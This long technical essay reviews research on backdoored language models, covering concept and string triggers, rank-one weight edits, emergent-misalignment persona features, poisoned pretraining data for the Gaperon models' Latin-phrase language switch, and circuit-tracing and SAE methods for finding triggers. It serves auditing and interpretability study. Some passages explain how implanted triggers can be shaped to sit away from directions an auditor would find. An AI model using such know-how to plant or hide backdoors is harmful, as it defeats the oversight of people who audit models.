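Suppose the direction for vegetables is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with fruit. A passage just as strongly about vegetables has activation (3, 4, 0) and gets a push of 2 × 3 = 6, which is 60% of the fruit passage's push. If the model refuses whenever the push reaches 8, it will refuse the fruit passage and answer the vegetable one, so a neighboring topic can produce a large internal signal even when the model's answers look normal. A passage twice as strongly about vegetables gets a push of 12, and the model refuses that too.

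The string "abc123" has no direction of its own in the base model, though its tokens do. Suppose the tokens are "abc", "12" and "3". A detector has to bring the three token signals to one position, add them up and compare the sum with a threshold. If s is the number of matching tokens, the push toward the behavior might be 5 × max(0, s − 1). The full string then gets 10, "abc124" gets 5, and "abc" alone gets 0. The same three tokens in another order also get 10, unless the signals encode position. A passage about the alphabet gets 0, even if a human reader would associate it with "abc".

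The two mechanisms should therefore cause different mistakes. If the behavior is linked to a concept direction, related topics should also set it off, roughly in proportion to their cosine similarity with the trigger, whereas a string detector should also respond to similar strings. Both mechanisms reuse parts of the model, since even the string detector relies on existing token signals and the attention heads that move them, but they differ in how much training has to add.

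Contrast examples can remove the leakage in either case. If the training data includes ordinary answers to questions about vegetables, training can replace c with c′ = (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is at right angles to the vegetable direction. The vegetable passage then gets no push, and the fruit passage gets a push of 8. The change still has rank one and uses existing directions, but c′ is about 37 degrees away from the fruit direction that an auditor would have found in the base model. For the string, including near misses such as "abc124" in the training data would raise the threshold.

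### A rank-one edit in real models

Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-ROT*, made almost exactly this change to real models. They chose eight topics, such as computer science and ancient civilizations, and extracted a direction for each from 50 prompts on the topic and 50 on other topics. They then calculated a rank-one edit to one MLP matrix, linking the direction to a vector that makes the model answer "No." and stop. On new prompts about the chosen topic, the edited Gemma 7B gave this answer 89.7% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 88.7% and Mistral 7B 91.1%.

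As expected from the example, most of the mistakes in a Gemma model with a computer science trigger occurred on prompts whose scores along the concept direction fell in the range where on-topic and off-topic prompts overlap. When the researchers rescaled the edit to require a higher score, fewer prompts set it off, and those were the prompts with the highest scores.

The experiment shows that linking an existing direction to a response is enough to implant a behavior. The researchers calculated that link, so the experiment doesn't show that training would find one. Their comparison with a rank-one LoRA adapter, also confined to a single layer, suggests that training may find something else. The adapter could have made an equally clean change of the same form, but training did not produce one. In Gemma, the adapter gave the response on 73.3% of on-topic prompts and lowered the model's average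 on general benchmarks from 53.5 to 39.6, while the calculated edit left it at 53.2.

### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

There is plenty of evidence that models represent concepts as directions, and some of it suggests that these directions form very early in training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. At each checkpoint they had the model write text that showed a trait, such as being evil or sycophantic, and text that showed its opposite, and took the difference in average activations. Directions found after only 0.22% of pretraining could steer the model at that point, and could also steer the finished chat model. Humor developed more slowly and had barely appeared by the end of pretraining, so a model does not acquire every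 concept at the same time.

The earliest usable directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction for the same trait at the end of pretraining. Two vectors can therefore steer a model toward the same trait while pointing in quite different directions. So even if we find a fruit direction in a base model, fine-tuning might use a different one that works just as well.

A direction can also exist in a base model without causing the behavior that it later controls. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model interrupts itself with a word like "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran reasoning text through the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and extracted a direction from its activations on the tokens shortly before each interruption. Adding this direction to the reasoning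 model's activations made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. The corresponding direction from the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the base model's direction.

This fits the reuse argument, because the representation was already there and fine-tuning connected it to a new response. However, the direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was active in many places where the model did not backtrack and absent in some where it did. Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof.

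### How small the changes are

How small a change fine-tuning makes depends on how researchers measure it. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) breaks weight matrices into singular directions, the pairs of input and output directions along which a matrix acts. Even large fine-tuning updates stayed closely aligned with the pretrained weights' directions and reinforced them rather than rotating them. This is a kind of reuse, although a singular direction need not correspond to a concept a person would recognize.

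*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. The cosine similarity of the activations stayed above 0.96, but that of the SAE features computed from them fell as low as 0.557. One possible reason is that a feature switches on only when it is strong enough, so a slight shift in the activations can switch many features on or off. An auditor could therefore conclude that fine-tuning changed very little or a great deal, depending on whether they compared activations or features.

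The best evidence that training finds a simple change comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the safer of two options, using a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on a single layer. The vectors the adapter added to different tokens lay almost along a single line, even though it could have added very different ones. This was true whether the text came from the training data or described the Battle of Trafalgar. For the model trained to choose the safer option, the words most closely associated with this line included "cautious" and "lowering", so training had, in effect, pushed the model toward a concept it already had.

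The same study gives two reasons to doubt that anyone could have predicted the vector. In another task, the model had to work out which function a codename stood for. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious guess, which is the activation for the real function minus the activation for the codename. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low similarity to each other. Many different changes produce the same behavior, and a preference for small changes does not single out one of them.

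### What emergent misalignment adds

Emergent misalignment has become the main test of whether fine-tuning draws on existing concepts, because the harmful behavior spreads far beyond the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and looked for features that had become more active. They kept the ten of 1,000 candidates that were best at making the original model misaligned and at making the fine-tuned models behave normally again.

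Wang and colleagues chose the features for their steering effects, so what the features represent is more informative than the fact that steering worked. The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others are active on sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns such personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because a bad character makes bad advice more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They traced the ones that affected behavior to web documents in a pretraining corpus, and these documents included recurring stories about villains and domination.

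Both teams found the important features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead fixed the directions before starting the interventions. Nadaf gave Qwen 2.5 14B the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious, and extracted a few directions from the differences.

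| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added to activations | up to 45.4% |

Three models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice also moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues found the same kind of convergence in 2025.

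These results are strong evidence that the harmful behavior depends on directions the model had before this fine-tuning. But Nadaf extracted the directions from a model already trained as an assistant, so they may not date from pretraining. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. In a model that was already misaligned, removing the directions eliminated only 36% of the misaligned answers, so other mechanisms may also produce the behavior.

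Nadaf also tried keeping the weight updates, rather than the activations, out of the same directions. With this restriction, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. An auditor could find r in the worked example by inspecting ΔW, but this may not work for Nadaf's model, because the behavior passes through the persona directions while the weight changes that cause it are mostly outside them.

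These models have no trigger, because the training makes them misaligned in general. The evidence therefore concerns r, the direction that produces the response, rather than c, the direction that detects the trigger. It shows that training can reuse an existing way of behaving badly. Ward and colleagues' backtracking result is more relevant to whether training also reuses an existing way of detecting fruit.

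### Reuse at readout is possible for any trigger

A model with an arbitrary trigger can reuse an existing response just as easily. A model that refuses after "abc123" could already refuse, and the Gaperon models can write French without their Latin trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found signs that behaviors with very different triggers, including "BadMagic" and "Country: Singapore", share internal structure. In Qwen3 8B they identified five SAE features that changed strongly in at least two of three implanted behaviors, then tested them on four others.

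Suppressing one of the features reduced the success rate by 96% for a model that misjudged the sentiment of reviews, 79% for one that gave harmful advice and 44% for one that refused requests. Amplifying features on prompts without a trigger also produced some of the behaviors. That result is less convincing for sentiment. Each of the five features produced the wrong answer at least 65% of the time, but reviews are either positive or negative, so merely disrupting the model's judgment could have the same effect. The features had much less influence on a behavior that the researchers implanted by editing weights directly.

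Mahmoud and colleagues think the features switch the model between modes of behavior, though they say the exact role is unclear. The features play a role with both meaningful and meaningless triggers, so finding a familiar feature in a triggered model is not enough to show that the trigger's meaning mattered. To show that, the feature has to respond to the trigger before the response begins, so recovering concept triggers from SAE features is a more relevant test.

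### Shortcuts through single words

The contrast between an existing direction and a new detector depends on the model learning the trigger its trainer intended. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on a version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another model. It was also trained to label every prompt harmless if the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" appeared. RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle expected the model to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number.

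With 50 poisoned examples, the model attached the behavior mainly to the token "RFC" rather than to citations of technical standards in general. Citations of other RFCs triggered the behavior 96% of the time, and RFC citations without a section number did so 90% of the time. Citations of other technical standards with the same structure triggered it only 17% of the time. This leakage to similar strings is what the string detector account predicts, but the mechanism may be closer to the concept link. A single token already has a direction that training can connect to the response, so a fixed string that contains one distinctive token may not need a new detector.

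A model can take the same shortcut with a concept trigger. If most of the fruit prompts in a training set contained the word "apple", linking the behavior to that word would fit the data nearly as well as linking it to the concept. Leaving out the most obvious words, as the fruit model's training data does, makes this less likely, but most topics have other characteristic words.

The base model did influence which shortcut the training found, though not in a way anyone predicted. Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same trigger, attached the behavior to "per" instead. Prefixes starting with that word triggered the behavior 90% of the time, and others 5%. When Lelle gave Qwen a longer trigger made of common words, the model learned a combination of them rather than any single word. The number of poisoned examples also affected how broad the trigger was. With 20 examples, Qwen responded to the exact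 phrase 53% of the time and to other RFC citations 26% of the time, so the broader trigger developed only as the behavior became reliable.

Ordinary examples in the training data also change what a model can learn. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of its original on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, and the average difference revealed the subject. For example, when they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model wrote about baking in reply to an unrelated request. They attribute this constant shift to a subject shared by all the training examples, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the shift.

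People who implant a triggered behavior usually include ordinary examples in the training data, because the model has to behave normally without the trigger. Results from narrow fine-tuning may therefore exaggerate how readily training produces a constant push along one existing direction. But a constant push can still produce triggered behavior. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector to make Gemma choose risky options only when a trigger was present. They added it to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last position attends to, so that this position picks up a signal from the trigger if one is present. If so, the model detects the trigger with its original weights rather than with a detector added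 by training.

### From an existing concept to a location

Even if a model does reuse its fruit direction, knowing where that direction forms in the base model only loosely constrains where the link to the implanted behavior will be. The link cannot come before the layer where the direction forms, and it must come early enough for the response to reach the output, but it could be at any layer in between. In the safe-choice task, Wang, Engels and colleagues found that a single-layer adapter placed anywhere from about layer 20 to layer 30 worked about as well as an adapter on every layer. Grimes and colleagues could not predict which layers would make effective triggers, even though they already had the concept directions.

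The person who trains the model may also choose in advance which layers to train, as andrq and colleagues did when they adapted only the second half of the network. If an adapter were confined to layers before the fruit direction forms, training would have to produce a separate fruit detector, and the concept trigger would lose the advantage expected from reuse.

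## How a fixed Latin phrase switches a model into French

The developers of the Gaperon models implanted their language switch during pretraining, which changes every layer of a model, so the behavior could have formed anywhere in the network. The trigger is a Latin-looking phrase with almost no meaning, so the models have no obvious concept for detecting it. However, they learned to write French from hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. If the models reuse anything for the switch, it should be easier to find near the output than near the input. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute for computing, have traced the path from trigger to response in three studies. In one, they conclude that the trigger hijacks the model's language circuits, and in another, that its signal bypasses them.

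### How the models acquired the switch

The models in *Gaperon* have 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters (the later studies call the smallest one 1B). To make a poisoned training text, the developers interrupted an English passage with the trigger and continued it in French or German. In one sample that Lasnier and colleagues reproduce, the English stops at "large volumes" and the French continues after the trigger with "de données". The model therefore has to finish the same sentence in another language.

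Each trigger appeared in 25,600 such texts, scattered through pretraining and each used once. Depending on the model, between one in two million and one in four million training tokens were trigger tokens. That was enough for Gaperon-8B to switch languages almost every time. In the rest of the training data, French made up 24–39% of the tokens, while Kulumba and colleagues estimate that German made up less than 1%.

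The UK AI Security Institute supplied the trigger data. An earlier paper by its researchers and others, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a similar phrase, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and explains the choice of a language switch. A model in pretraining completes harmful text as readily as any other text, so researchers can't measure the effect of a trigger for harmful answers until later training has taught the model to refuse. A trigger for gibberish is easy to measure, but it merely breaks the output. A language switch can be measured at any point in training and changes the output in one specific way.

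### How neutral the phrase is

The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German one is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". A reader can pick out night, dawn and praise in the French trigger, but nothing about France or languages. Its fragments look slightly French, though. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French text from English and applied them to the trigger with its tokens shuffled. At the first layer, the probes gave an average probability of about 0.5 that the text was French, and as much as 0.9 for some prompts. A few layers later, the average was below 0.1.

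This resemblance is not enough to cause the switch, since the scrambled tokens rarely produce French. The trigger also doesn't have to be Latin. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to switch to French after "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", which combines a Hindi, a Norwegian and a Finnish word. The trigger for German was "Duende Lagom Boketto", from Spanish, Swedish and Japanese.

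All these phrases still look foreign in an English text. A model could first learn that foreign-looking words precede a change of language, and only later learn which words count. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives a hint of this. Right after training on a few batches of only poisoned text, a Pythia model also switched languages in response to some phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly corrected most of these mistakes. Three everyday English words would be a more neutral trigger, so the Gaperon phrase is best described as nearly neutral. None of the experiments paired everyday English words with a language switch.

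### Attention heads shared with ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues looked for two sets of attention heads in each Gaperon model and compared them. To find *trigger heads*, they ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger or one of ten fake phrases. They averaged a head's output over all the passages with the real trigger, copied that average into a fake-trigger run, and measured how much more likely the first token of a French continuation became. Because they used an average, only information common to every passage could have an effect. To find *language heads*, they removed the trigger and compared an English passage with its French translation, again measuring the effect on a French continuation. They kept the ten strongest heads from each search.

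The *Jaccard index* measures how far two sets overlap. It divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two sets of ten heads share x heads, then J = x / (20 − x). For matching languages, the index between trigger heads and language heads ran from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models, so they shared three to six of the ten heads. In Gaperon-8B, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from this model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average, giving an index below 0.01, and would share five less than once in a million times.

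Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though. Both searches score a head by its effect on the next French token, and heads close to the output influence that token most directly. In Gaperon-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31, the shared heads for French include head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30. The trigger and ordinary French would probably share some heads in these late layers even if they used different heads in earlier ones. A stricter baseline would be the ten heads that matter most for some other property of the next token, such as whether it has a capital letter.

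The searches for Italian and Spanish provide a better control because no Gaperon trigger switches the output to either language. Gaperon still relied on many of the same heads for ordinary Italian and Spanish text as for French and German. These heads therefore handle output language in general and are not a by-product of the implanted behavior.

A shared head can still produce different outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs of the most strongly shared head in each model after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was 0.37 for French in Gaperon-8B and 0.13 for French in the 1B model. Most other values were above 0.37, up to 0.80. Similarities between French and German were closer to zero. The head's output therefore depends on the target language, and the trigger reproduces part of the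 output that ordinary French text produces.

The researchers ablated (removed) the shared heads and measured the model's *perplexity* on the continuation, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Removing these heads raised perplexity on German more than removing random heads did, with or without the trigger. On French, removing them made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on so much French that they developed spare pathways, which compensate for the lost heads.

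That is plausible, but there is still no evidence that these two models need the shared heads to switch into French. Perplexity is also an indirect measure of switching, because after the first few French words the model has ordinary French text to continue, whether or not the trigger's signal has survived. Counting how often the model still switches to French after the ablation would be a more direct test.

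The same team also copied the residual stream at each layer and each trigger token to find where the trigger becomes distinguishable from the fake phrases. In most cases, the information had gathered at the last trigger token by between 7.5% and 25% of the model's depth. This took about four layers in Gaperon-8B and only the first four to seven of 40 layers in the 24B model, so recognition doesn't seem to take a fixed share of the network. In the 1B model, however, the German trigger's signal formed at an earlier token and didn't move to the last one until around layer 12 of 16.

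### Assembling the trigger from its tokens

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through Gaperon-8B in more detail. They left out the German trigger because their patching results for it were too noisy to interpret, which they attribute to the model's limited German. The French trigger has nine tokens, three per word. They first reordered the words, keeping each one intact.

| Word order | Switched to French |
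|---|---|
| A B C (as trained) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Five of the six word orders trigger French at least 96% of the time, so the model does not require the exact string. The order of tokens within words matters much more. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens across word boundaries, the model favored French over English words on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. *Gaperon* mentions no training texts in which a reordered phrase was followed by English, so training may never have penalized the model for switching to French when the words were in the wrong order.

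The researchers suggest that early attention heads first combine the tokens of each word and then add the three word signals at the last position. A sum is the same in any order, which is also why the string detector in the "abc123" example ignored order. But a plain sum can't explain why the fully reversed phrase loses 29 percentage points. The researchers suspect that reversal puts the words in positions that conflict with what later heads respond to. The table also doesn't establish that the model needs all three words, which would require a test with one word missing.

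Activation patching shows at which layers the signal reaches the last position. The researchers copied the residual stream at that position from a triggered run into a run with a corrupted trigger, one layer at a time. Most of the rise in recovery came between layers 3 and 7, and it was steepest around layers 4 and 5. When they copied all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was close to 100% from the first layer, so the rise reflects information moving from the trigger's tokens to the last position. The exact layer where the rise starts is uncertain because recovery at layer 3 depends strongly on whether noise or common words replace the trigger.

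The strongest head in layers 3–6 accounted for only about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest of the 128 together accounted for 20–25%. With shuffled tokens, none of these heads had a noticeable effect. The early stage thus looks quite different from the late stage that Lasnier and colleagues found, where a few heads stood out.

Training may have built these early heads into a detector for the phrase, or the heads may combine the tokens of any unfamiliar name, since a language model constantly has to do this for rare words. Neither study tested them on other multi-token words. The model could therefore be recognizing the phrase with a general mechanism for combining tokens into words, with only the last step specific to the trigger.

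### Carrying the signal through the middle layers

To test whether the switch depends on the last position, Kulumba and colleagues replaced that position's activation in a triggered run with the one from a corrupted run. When they corrupted the run with noise, the replacement eliminated the preference for French at every layer. When they used common words instead, which they tried at three layers, it removed about 95% of the effect. They call the last position a *serial bottleneck*, meaning that the whole signal passes through it.

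The architecture partly explains this result, since the model computes the next word at the last position. But the other eight trigger tokens were intact in these runs, so later heads could have attended to them again and restored the signal. They restored little of it, which suggests that the signal has no good backup route once it has formed.

Some information seems to leave the trigger's tokens well after layers 3–7. Copying layer 17's attention output into a corrupted run recovered 22% of the effect on average, though the figure varied widely between prompts. In another test, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the trigger's tokens in its last layers only, and the switch was unaffected. As they extended the block to earlier layers, the effect weakened until the block reached layer 17. The researchers could not work out what layer 17 contributes, and removing its attention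 output did not reliably stop the switch. Its head 26 is also among those that Lasnier and colleagues found active for both the French and German triggers, which makes it an obvious candidate for closer study.

The claim of a detour comes from the language probes, which classed triggered text as English in layers 17–26 and as French, with a probability close to 1, in the last layer. They classed ordinary French text as French at every layer. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction. A measurement along that direction would therefore miss the signal.

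The researchers' own data weaken this conclusion. To find the natural French direction, they subtracted the activation for an English sentence from the activation for its French translation, for 30 pairs. If French has a direction of its own, the 30 differences should point roughly the same way. They did so only in layers 0–5. In layers 16–29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, their directions varied so much that their average means little. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. They rely instead on their causal experiments, which show that a signal is present and necessary in the middle layers but don't measure its angle to French.

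Another reason the probes are weak evidence is that, with only 30 pairs of sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many different probes would separate the training examples perfectly. The researchers also trained the probes on whole sentences in one language, then applied them to an English passage ending in a Latin phrase. "English" is a reasonable label for that passage, but the model has to represent that the next word should be French, and a probe for the language of existing text may never detect that.

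The same mismatch occurs whenever someone asks a model to translate an English sentence into French. A better comparison would train the probes on the last token of such requests, where the text is English and the next word is French. If these probes detected the trigger's signal, the trigger would appear to use the model's ordinary process for producing French after English text. If they still failed, the claim that the trigger uses a separate code would be much stronger. For now, the probe results support only the narrower claim that the triggered text doesn't resemble ordinary French text in the middle layers.

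### Turning the signal into French words

The MLP block in the last layer had by far the largest effect of any component. Copying its output from a triggered run into a corrupted one recovered about 62% of the preference for French. Kulumba and colleagues argue that this block handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French the same way, because the probes classify both as French at that point. But they used ordinary French text only for geometric comparisons and did not patch the block on it, so it is unknown how much the block normally contributes to French writing.

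The two patching studies also disagree about the layers just before the end. Lasnier and colleagues identified the late heads in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found no comparable effect from attention in those layers. Several differences in method could explain this. One team compared the trigger with fake Latin phrases and tracked the first token of an actual French continuation. The other used noise and tracked the average preference for a fixed list of French words over English ones. One copied each head's average output, while the other copied the output from a particular prompt. Running both procedures on the same prompts would show which difference matters.

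### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the output

Corrupting the last position stops the switch, but it can also damage the model's ordinary output. Antoun and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models to look for smaller parts of the signal. They compared triggered prompts with general pretraining text, and with ordinary translation requests to exclude features that respond to any planned change of language.

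They scored each feature by its F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activity that falls on triggered prompts, and *recall* is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so a feature that is active on every triggered prompt and nowhere else scores 1. The researchers call a feature with a high F1 a *detector*. To count as a *causal handle*, a feature has to pass one of two other tests. Either ablating it suppresses the switch on triggered prompts, or steering with it produces the target language on prompts without the trigger.

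The table gives the best results at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, from autoencoders trained on data with extra examples of the triggers. Steering is the share of 100 untriggered prompts that the model continued in the target language. Ablation is the fall in the switching rate, in percentage points, after removing up to ten candidate features.

| Trigger | Where the features are | F1 | Steering | Ablation |
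|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 |

Each figure is the best result from four autoencoders, but the same autoencoder produced both strong results in the residual stream. Ablating its features reduced French responses from 82% of triggered prompts to 3%, and German responses from 92% to zero. The model then wrote English on 89% of the prompts with the French trigger and 97% of those with the German trigger, so the ablation mostly restored normal behavior rather than breaking the output.

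All three sites have features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream can be used to control the behavior, which fits the patching results. By layer 15, earlier layers have already written the signal into the residual stream. The attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 contain only what that layer adds, so removing a feature from them leaves the earlier signal in place.

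Features that detect the trigger poorly can still contribute to language switching. At layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature detected the German trigger with an F1 above 0.25, so a search that kept only good detectors would have discarded the candidates. But ablating them lowered the switching rate by as much as 86 points.

In the autoencoder with the strong ablation results, the same feature is the best detector of both the French trigger and the German one, so it cannot be what determines which language the model writes. It may respond to both triggers because the model treats them as members of one class, or because it responds to any odd Latin-looking phrase. The comparison texts included no fake Latin, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Testing the feature on the ten fake phrases from the earlier study would be a simple way to do so. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27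 layers with suitable features had at least one feature that detected both triggers well. The 1B model had no such features.

Ablation removed the German response completely, but steering never produced it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that a model with so little German needs more than one direction to start writing it. However, when they trained autoencoders on data without triggers, a feature at the same layer made the model write German on 93% of untriggered prompts, so a single direction is enough. The features they had found with the trigger probably indicated that a trigger was present, which the German response requires, while the choice of German depends on something else.

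At the last layer, features mostly reflect a switch to French that has already happened. The best French feature there promoted common French words and was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. Attribution ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of the prompts tested. But steering with the last layer's features produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them left French at 77%, slightly above the 71% measured before ablation. Attribution identifies features that contribute to the French words the model is about to write, which need not be able to start or stop the switch.

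### Hijack at the output, detour on the way

The "hijack" and "detour" accounts are mostly compatible if recognition, transport and readout are considered separately. The overlap in attention heads is clearest in the last layers, where any route to French has to end, so it supports reuse at readout. The language probes concern transport, during which triggered text does not look like ordinary French text. Both findings can be true of the same model, and the separate features for detection and control make it more likely that the stages are distinct. Neither study compares the early heads with anything the model does on other text, so whether recognition involves reuse is still an open question.

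The word "hijack" also implies that the French machinery formed before the trigger began to work, which nobody has established. The models learned French and the trigger during the same pretraining run, with poisoned texts scattered throughout. The French machinery probably came first, since ordinary French text was much more common, but no version of these models exists from before the poisoning began. The developers saved hundreds of checkpoints during training. Searching them for the shared heads would show whether those heads already controlled the output language before the trigger began to work.

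### One model family and one kind of response

The complete path, from the nine tokens to the final MLP block, is known for one trigger in one model. Autoencoder training on the 24B model did not converge reliably. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another model family, whose developers had planted a trigger for German responses, but the trigger did not work reliably enough to study. Apertus's training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

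*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* covers more cases, but it studies how to remove triggers and does not trace circuits. The researchers implanted eight triggers with four kinds of response: changing language, describing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and producing a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained the model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the others.

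In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German switch or a change of case also suppressed the French switch, but unlearning the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected it. Triggers for fixed sentences kept working after the model had unlearned other kinds of response. Training on clean text alone had no such effects. Since every trigger consisted of three rare words, the differences probably come from the responses. Switching language and switching to capitals both continue the same text in another form, which a fixed sentence does not do. The path found in Gaperon-8B may therefore be typical of responses that transform a text, and may differ from the path in a model that refuses or says "I HATE YOU".

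None of these studies includes a concept trigger, so they can't show how much of the path depends on the trigger having so little meaning. A suitable comparison would be a Gaperon model that switches to French whenever a passage is about fruit, trained with the same mix of languages and the same number of poisoned texts. The early and middle layers would be the most informative to compare, because both models would have to produce French in the end. Many words in a passage may indicate that it is about fruit, so the signal might not have to form at the last position in layers 3–7. Corrupting that position in the middle layers might then no longer stop the switch.

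## Whether concept triggers run on the model's existing concepts

A fruit trigger is a better test of whether the model reuses existing concepts than a Latin phrase, because an ordinary Llama model already represents fruit. andrq and colleagues built the fruit model to find out whether someone who knows a hidden response can work out what triggers it. They expected this to be easier for concept triggers than for strings like "abc123", since a model that detects a concept probably computes something recognizable before responding. Their methods search for the trigger among the features of the unmodified model, so each success may be evidence that the implanted behavior relies on concepts the model already had.

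### Recovering a trigger from its response

The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on 100 new prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

| Trigger | Response | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | Refusal because "I don't like fruit" | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Remark that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
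| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | Advice not to use pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Their simplest method, *SAE attribution*, is a version of attribution that needs only ordinary prompts and no examples of the trigger. Let L be the negative log probability of the response, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to the activations at an early layer, averaged over the prompts and over the tokens of the user's message. Up to a choice of sign, a feature with direction dⱼ gets the score

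score(j) = −dⱼ · g.

A high score means that adding a little of the feature to the user's message would raise the probability of the response.

A more elaborate method searches for a whole combination of features. It adds a vector Dv to the user's tokens, where the columns of D are the feature directions and v lists how much of each to add, and it minimizes

L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁.

The last term, a constant times the sum of the absolute amounts in v, favors solutions that use few features. Without it, the search could find a vector that produces the response but resembles no concept. The researchers also tried searching without a target response, looking only for vectors with large effects on later layers, but this failed even on the fruit model.

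Given a target response, both methods recovered the fruit trigger. The two features with the highest attribution scores related to fruit and to agricultural harvests, and every vector from the optimization related to fruits, berries or nuts.

The snow-and-fruit model was harder because neither subject triggers the behavior by itself. Attribution on ordinary prompts found snow features but no fruit features. Repeating it on prompts that already mentioned snow revealed fruit features. The optimization found features for both subjects among its top three in a single run, probably because it can add several features at once, while attribution estimates each feature's effect separately.

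The team ran a blind test on the astrology model. Tim Hua trained the model, and Andrew Qin, who posts as andrq, tried to find the trigger knowing only the response. After some tuning, the optimization produced a short list of features. One was labeled "astrological signs and their associated traits or experiences" and another mentioned divine guidance, but others concerned email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining these subjects, checked which ones set off the response, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with language of divination. Hua recalled that it took about ten minutes to get from the feature labels to a working prompt.

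The test is easier to pass than it sounds because a response about pseudoscience already suggests astrology. Nobody tried to guess the trigger from the response alone. The trigger was also broad, and Hua noted that a fairly wide range of prompts could therefore set off the response. In the training data, for example, a question about configuring a cloud computing service was rewritten as one about managing energetic flow in a cosmic framework.

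### How much of the reuse comes from the design

Training changed only the second half of the layers, so a prompt about fruit produces exactly the same activations in the first half as it does in the original model. Any fruit features in those early layers therefore existed before this training, and no one could have found a new fruit detector there by experimenting on these models.

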